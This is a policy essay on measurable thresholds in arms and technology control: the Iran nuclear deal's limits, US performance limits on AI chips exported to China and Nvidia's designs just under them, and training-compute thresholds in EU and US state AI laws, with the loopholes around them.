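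The one-year goal did not appear in the agreement. Inspectors checked enrichment levels, the amount of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges, all of which, like missile diameter under the 600 mm rule in Iraq, they could measure long before a weapon existed. The one-year figure was an estimate based on those quantities, and it covered only the time needed to produce the material, not the time needed to make a weapon from it. It also assumed there was no secret enrichment plant, so the deal added monitoring of uranium mines and centrifuge workshops.

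The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran store most of the centrifuges it removed, under IAEA monitoring, instead of destroying them. Estimates of its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, therefore depended partly on how quickly it could reinstall them. The limits were also temporary. President Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that by about the thirteenth year, better centrifuges could shrink the breakout time almost to zero.

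### Small overruns and the deal's collapse

The early overruns involved heavy water, which is used in some reactors and can help a country make plutonium, the other main bomb material. The deal estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required it to export any excess. Inspectors found 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes that November. Iran shipped the surplus abroad each time, and the other governments did not treat either overrun as grounds for ending the deal. Iran argued that the estimate was not a strict limit, while critics said that tolerating small breaches would invite larger ones.

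A commission of the deal's members also agreed not to count a tiny amount of low-enriched uranium that Iran could not practically recover from waste. This was sensible, but the commission did not publish the decision at first, and ISIS, the American institute that had studied Iraq's missiles, criticised the secrecy.

President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to its main limits. Iran stayed within them for another year. On 1 July 2019 inspectors found that it had 205 kg of enriched uranium, measured by uranium content, above the permitted 202.8 kg. The excess was about 1 per cent, only slightly more than in the first heavy-water overrun. This time, however, Iran had announced the breach in advance to press the other governments for economic relief.

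Iran raised enrichment to 4.5 per cent in July 2019, 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent in April 2021. In 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in one or two weeks.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and that September Britain, France and Germany used the deal's procedure to restore UN sanctions. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, apart from one at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025. By mid-November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors into that plant or back into any of the bombed sites. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the IAEA as saying it does not know the plant's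 exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material.

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location. Any current estimate of the time Iran would need is therefore largely a guess about what survived the bombing. On 19 November, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding that Iran restore the inspectors' access.

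## Performance limits on exported AI chips

Computers have become much faster, so any fixed limit on their speed eventually covers ordinary machines. The 20 per cent line for uranium enrichment, which American officials chose in 1954, doesn't have this problem because uranium's physical properties haven't changed.

### Computer limits before AI chips

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. These goods included fast computers, which could help engineers design nuclear weapons and missiles. CoCom closed in 1994, but the United States kept its own limits. US officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from the processors' design. In the early 1990s, they counted any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer.

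In October 1995 the Clinton administration introduced thresholds that varied by buyer. For a group of about 50 countries that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, exporters needed a licence to sell anything above 2,000 MTOPS to a military customer or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian one. The US government then kept raising both thresholds.

| Announced | Threshold for military customers (MTOPS) |
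|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 95-fold in just over six years, doubling about every eleven months on average. Individual processors were not improving that fast, but manufacturers had begun to sell servers with many processors. A buyer could start with a few processors and add more later, and export officials could do little about these upgrades after the sale.

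Congress slowed the adjustments with a 1997 law that required the president to notify it six months before a higher reporting threshold could take effect. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the restrictions. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the controls ineffective, largely because they applied to single machines, and a foreign weapons laboratory that could not buy one powerful computer could link dozens of weaker ones.

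In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind used in physics simulations. AI programs mostly use shorter numbers, which a chip can process much faster. The A100, a leading AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2020, can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but only 9.7 trillion 64-bit ones, so the 2006 measure missed most of what made the chip useful for AI.

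### Processing speed and links between chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced limits designed for AI chips. Its stated aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a law firm's summary, notes that the rule also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.

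The new measure multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processed. In later rules, regulators called the result total processing performance, or TPP. This puts arithmetic at different precisions on the same scale, so a chip that does 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores the same as one that does 200 trillion 8-bit operations.

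A chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100 met both conditions. It can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links to other chips run at 600 GB/s.

The bandwidth condition addressed the weakness the auditors had found in 2000. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep sending each other partial results. If the links are slow, the chips spend more time waiting.

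Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it cut the links of its next chip, the H100, from 900 GB/s to the same speed and sold it in China as the H800. Each chip's ordinary connection to the rest of its computer raised the total to 464 GB/s for the A800 and 528 GB/s for the H800, both under the limit of 600. The rule also covered chips that could be reprogrammed to reach the limit, but Nvidia said this was impossible with the A800.

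The H800 kept the H100's full TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit. This was legal because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, just as the lake treaty allowed a 1,500-horsepower boat with 20 seats. A rule covering chips that exceeded either limit would have included the H800 from the start.

### Performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth condition. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it also replied to public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter thought the rule so complex that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation. Others had asked for more time to comply, and the bureau answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

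The new rule used TPP and a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, Nvidia could have split an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the 4,800 limit. A buyer could then have linked them to recover the original performance. But the smaller chips would have had the same density as the H100, about 19, so a density limit would catch them.

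The rule put data-centre chips into two categories, which came to be known by their paragraph letters, a and b.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The bureau would normally refuse licences to send category a chips to China. For category b, an exporter could notify the bureau and wait to hear whether it needed a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes this as a notification requirement for chips just below the main limits. The requirement let the government see what Nvidia was selling before Nvidia shipped the chips. Gaming chips were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

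Nvidia designed new chips to stay outside both categories. The most important was the H20, which used the same silicon design as the H100, with most of its processing capacity disabled. It can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has an area of 814 square millimetres:

296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP was 32 points under the 2,400 limit, and its density was under the 3.2 limit that applies to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Nvidia's other new designs for China were similarly close to the limits.

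| Chip | Nearest limit | Chip's value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | TPP of 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9% |

This is very clear clustering at the limit. Nvidia could get so close because, unlike a designer of nuclear tests, it needed no margin for measurement error. A chip's TPP comes from its specifications, and the manufacturer sets it by choosing how many processing units to enable and how fast they run.

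Nvidia's Chinese customers still got much less performance per chip after the 2023 rule. The H800 had all of the H100's processing power, while the H20 had 15 per cent of it on the same amount of silicon. The rule did not limit how many chips a Chinese company could buy, much as the naval treaties did not limit the number of cruisers before 1930, so a company could buy seven H20s to match one H100. But seven chips cost more to make, take up more space and use more electricity than one.

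### Why memory bandwidth matters

Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read data from its own memory. The 2022 bandwidth condition excluded traffic to and from memory. The H20 can read 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a language model writes text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read the whole model about 57 times a second, which limits it to about 57 tokens per second for a single user. Each token also requires roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. The H20 can do these in half a millisecond, so it spends nearly all its time waiting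 for memory.

When the chip reads a prompt, it can process many tokens together, so it reads the parameters far less often than when it generates text, and the arithmetic takes most of the time.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Time to read a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Top writing speed for one user | 48 tokens per second | 57 tokens per second |

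These are upper limits that ignore various overheads. Companies also serve many users at once, so each pass through the parameters produces a token for every user, which makes the H100's extra processing power matter more. Even so, a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP could be about as useful as the H100 for generating text.

Memory became more important after late 2024, when developers began releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train these models partly by having them write many attempts at a problem and rewarding the successful ones. Chips suited to generating text are therefore useful for part of the training too.

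The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. These controls made it harder for Chinese companies such as Huawei to build their own AI chips. They did not apply to memory that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with 96 gigabytes of it.

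### What Chinese developers did with the chips

The best evidence on the H800 comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published unusually detailed accounts of its work. In December 2024 it released V3, a model trained on 2,048 H800s for the equivalent of about 57 days. DeepSeek estimated that the run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well on many tests as OpenAI's o1, then a leading American model.

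DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower links by setting aside about 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800, roughly 15 per cent, to manage traffic between chips. This required low-level code. They also designed the model so that the chips exchanged less data. The 2022 rule therefore hindered DeepSeek, but a skilled team could reduce the effect with software. The 2023 rule's limits on processing power are harder to get around this way, because software cannot restore processing units that Nvidia has disabled.

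DeepSeek trained its models on chips that the controls had allowed, so R1 does not prove that the controls failed, as is sometimes claimed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. He had an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but his complaint is consistent with the record of what DeepSeek bought.

Demand for the H20 was also strong. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, even though the government stopped sales before the quarter ended.

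### The H20 stopped, then released

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. In effect, the letter added memory bandwidth to the quantities the rules counted and used an existing product to set the limit, much as SALT II used the SS-19 to define a light missile. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell.

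In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences after all, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. They summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip had a hidden way for outsiders to control it, which Nvidia denied, and few sales followed.

### The terms for the H200

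On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s and a TPP of 15,832, which is the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said that 25 per cent of the proceeds would go to the United States.

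The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which followed in January, kept the licence requirement but changed how officials judge applications. They now consider a chip for China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

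The new limits seem to fit products that were already on sale. The rule names two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, just under both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well over the limit.

Unlike the earlier rules, the January rule also lets an exporter send China at most half as much of a product, measured in total TPP, as it has shipped to customers in the United States. This removes the reason to design a chip like the H20 specially for China, because a chip with no American customers would have an allowance of zero. The allowance for an older chip can still be large, because the rule counts American shipments since the chip first went on sale. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send up to half a million to China, even if those customers had since moved on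 to a better chip.

The rule also defines memory bandwidth broadly. It counts traffic to memory both inside and outside the chip's package, and any traffic an exporter leaves out of this total must be counted in the figure for links to other chips. This makes it harder to move bandwidth to a connection that neither figure covers.

An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment and confirm that the chips do not exceed the declared specifications. Naval officers in the 1930s had no such way to check a foreign cruiser. The testing also has a financial purpose. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the H200 is made in Taiwan and has to enter the United States for the tests. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a legal journal article, notes that a 25 per cent tariff would presumably apply when the chips enter.

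Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

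China had started to limit imports itself. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of the largest Chinese internet companies. Each had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on that scale.

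### Renting chips in other countries

The chip limits applied to exports, so they depended on where a chip went and who owned it. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. This was avoidance in the sense used for ships and missiles, as long as the company that owned the chips was not Chinese, whereas smuggling is a violation. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted that some of the company's chips ended up in China.

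The 2023 rule already included the ownership condition, but some companies wondered whether it still applied after the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader system of licences that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies still needed a licence, wherever they were. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that this requirement remained in force because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also allowed legitimate data centre operators to keep using the chips they had.

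A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. It applies worldwide, including when an operator that already has the chips starts serving such customers. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally cancelled most of the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

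The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. If an H200 does the same work per hour as an H800, a company under the threshold could repeat that run in about five months. The threshold limits how quickly a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips, and it makes the largest models impractical.

To stop operators from dividing their capacity, the rule adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and balance work as one system. A Chinese company might still rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, which needs fast links between all the chips, but well for running finished models, because each site can serve its own users.

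The bureau also relies on exporters to know who the final customers are. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the press release for the November rule says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

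### The argument over the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that AI has military uses and that China cannot yet make enough good chips of its own. *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it would gain commercially from a ban. Senators from both parties made the national security case at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that Chinese developers' remote access to American chips "cannot be tolerated".

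Huang replies that restrictions help Huawei by giving it a protected home market, and that licensed sales preserve American influence. Nvidia would profit from those sales. Kessler argued similarly in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

China's behaviour in 2026 weakens Huang's argument. The United States allowed the H200 sales, but Beijing restricted the imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Looser American rules would not necessarily have won those customers back. Huang may still be right about the earlier years, since the controls gave Beijing a strong reason to seek independence. James reports that Chinese chips now dominate the home market.

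Both supporters and critics of the controls can cite the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. The chips suggest that Chinese companies still want American chips more than their government would like, which supporters would expect if Chinese chips were scarcer or worse. They also mean that, by late 2026, Beijing's import limit was doing more to keep the H200 out of China than any American performance limit.

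## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips. Newer laws apply to the companies that train AI models on those chips, with thresholds based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a single model. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

A developer can estimate the figure in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the training run. The other starts from the model's design. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for a standard language model:

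training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European Union's main threshold of 10^25.

### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but developers can test a model's abilities only once it exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people, argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that testing then may be too late, because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate training compute before a large run begins, because they reserve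 their chips in advance.

Compute also tracks cost. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and might average half that during training. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 56 million chip-hours, or $112 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. Developers would not reach a threshold at that level by accident, and students and small companies would fall below it.

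The link to capability is looser. If training methods and data quality stay the same, more compute makes a model better at predicting text by a predictable amount. These relationships, called "scaling laws", do not predict which abilities will appear at a given level of compute. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability, but prefers it because one number covers both model size and the amount of training data, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by making the model half as big and training it on twice as much text.

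### What the thresholds trigger

| Threshold | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 FLOP | Since August 2025 | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | Since August 2025 | Also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
| California, 10^26 FLOP | Since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
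| New York, 10^26 FLOP | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

None of these rules forbids developers from crossing the threshold, unlike the limits on warships and nuclear tests. The lower EU threshold is a rough guide to which models count as "general-purpose", and applies to models that generate language, or make images or video from text. Above 10^25, EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can contest this presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

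California's SB 53 has a second threshold, based on company size. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. These companies must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

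The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a frontier model the same way California does. New York opened a registration portal in November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These maximum fines are roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027. A federal order that required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations was in force only from October 2023 to January 2025.

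### Four ways to gain capability under the threshold

A developer could avoid these duties by using methods that make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four: heavy fine-tuning, reuse of an existing model, expansion of a model, and extra computing when people use the model.

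Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, although that estimate dates from 2023, before developers began to train reasoning models by rewarding successful answers. A developer could train a model to just under the threshold, then continue training on general data and call it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. From published scaling laws, they calculate that about 14.4 per cent more compute cuts a model's prediction error by 2 per cent, the smallest improvement they could reliably tell from chance. The exemption would spare people who make small changes, such as those behind the 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models online. But a developer could design around this limit too, by training a model with 9 × 10^25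 FLOP, fine-tuning it with 14 per cent more, and finishing at 1.03 × 10^26 without having to count the fine-tuning.

The main form of reuse is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Developers can also use a model that has already learned a task to speed up another model's trial-and-error training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of ten. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student.

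Expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a finished model, then training the enlarged model. Starting from the existing parameters saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. To allow for this, they suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious.

Finally, a model can use more computing per request, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can improve performance about as much as training with 100 times the compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding. Each answer also costs far more, so this would be an expensive way for a company with many customers to avoid a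 safety report, though a small group with one difficult task might accept the cost. The method resembles the upgrade margin in a missile, because the developer finishes counting training compute before anyone decides how much computing to use for an answer.

### Counting a distilled model

The Commission's guidelines, published after Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, settle some of these questions. Compute used by the original developer for fine-tuning counts, however small the amount. If a developer builds on existing parameters, the compute that produced them counts too, so expanding a model no longer leaves its earlier training out of the total. The guidelines still don't count the compute that expansion saves or the compute used when people run the model.

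The guidelines treat distillation less strictly. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 300 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens. It then uses the teacher to generate 5 trillion tokens of text and keeps the better half as part of the 10 trillion tokens used to train a student model with 50 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six.

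| Step | FLOP | Counts toward the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 5.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Teacher writes the text, including the discarded half | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Train the student | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Student's official total | 6.0 × 10^24 | |

The whole project uses 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the student's official total is 60 per cent of the EU threshold. If the company published the teacher's text, the total would fall to 3 × 10^24, because the guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly available data, on the grounds that such text may be indistinguishable from other public text. If the company released the teacher, the teacher would also count as a systemic-risk model. If it kept the teacher for research, the teacher might not count, since the EU definition leaves out models used for research and development before their release.

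How much this matters depends on how capable the student is. With a tenfold saving, a student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would match an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10^25, three times the threshold. But the tenfold estimate for distillation comes largely from students that were smaller or cheaper than their teachers, and not necessarily as capable. When Pistillo and Villalobos compare models of equal performance, the best distilled ones use 60 per cent less compute. At that rate, the student would match an ordinary model trained with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

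California and New York count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but their laws barely address distillation. They define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or plans to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. This wording suggests that if one company released an open model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another used 5 × 10^25 more to fine-tune it, neither would be a frontier developer, although the model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold.

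New York almost closed the distillation gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed the legislature, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. The governor negotiated changes and signed an amended law on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law's definition has no distillation clause. A company that trains a large teacher is still a frontier developer in both states, even if it never releases the teacher, so it would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a transparency report for the student.

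### Has a developer stayed under a threshold on purpose?

Pistillo and Villalobos give only hypothetical cases and name no company that has designed around a compute threshold. Designers of ships and chips built visibly close to their limits, so public estimates of training compute are one place to look for similar behavior by AI companies. The figures below come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and from Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

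| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the next threshold up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% of 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 40% of 10^25 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | 50% of 10^25 |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% of 10^26 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% of 10^26 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% of 10^26 |

None of these models is as close to a threshold as Nvidia's H20, which was 1.3 per cent under. Six models are too few to rule out clustering, and several of the figures are outside estimates. There are also ordinary explanations for the compute levels. DeepSeek was short of chips, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after the federal order had lapsed and before SB 53 became law.

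The largest companies probably have little incentive to avoid the thresholds. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and the performance lost by using less compute than planned would hurt them more than the staff time spent on a report.

Developers of open models have a better reason to stay under 10^25. EU law exempts models with a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both open and under the threshold. This could mean that their developers were avoiding the threshold, or that they wanted models other people could afford to run.

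A developer who did want to stay under the threshold would have some room in the measurement. The EU lets developers choose their own method, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train could therefore have an acceptable estimate of 9.5 × 10^24. Deliberately choosing a low figure would break the rule, since the estimate has to reflect the developer's best judgement. But developers measure their own compute, just as the builders of interwar cruisers measured their own tonnage.

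### When compute stops tracking capability

A threshold can also fail without anyone trying to avoid it. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would therefore take 10^25 after about two years at the slow end of that range, or about seven months at the fast end.

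OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from 2025, took about a quarter of the training compute of GPT-4, from 2023, yet the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the newer model as near the frontier. Of the two, only GPT-4 is above the EU threshold. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the reduction in compute came from better methods and how much from learning from larger models.

Meanwhile, chips have become faster and companies have spent more on them, which pushes other models over the threshold. About 20 models had passed 10^25 by the end of 2024. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

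The two trends call for opposite corrections. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would exclude many models that are no longer especially advanced, but on the estimates above it would also exclude GPT-5. Lowering it would cover the efficient models along with many harmless ones. Drift is harder to fix than avoidance because a drafter can close the distillation gap with a clause, as New York nearly did, but no single threshold will keep working while the relationship between compute and capability changes.

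SB 53 at least requires regular reviews of its definition of a frontier model. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition. It must use criteria close to the three tests in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which ask whether a threshold can be known early, measured easily and checked by outsiders. Any change would still require the legislature to act.

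### The case for a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms, but argue that the threshold only determines which models get a closer look, and that the tests that follow determine whether a model is dangerous. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill with a 10^26 threshold and asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold.

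The defence works well for models above the threshold. A model below it may never get a closer look, however dangerous it is. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. But for now developers must notify the Commission only when a model crosses the compute threshold, so officials would have to find a dangerous model below it themselves. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

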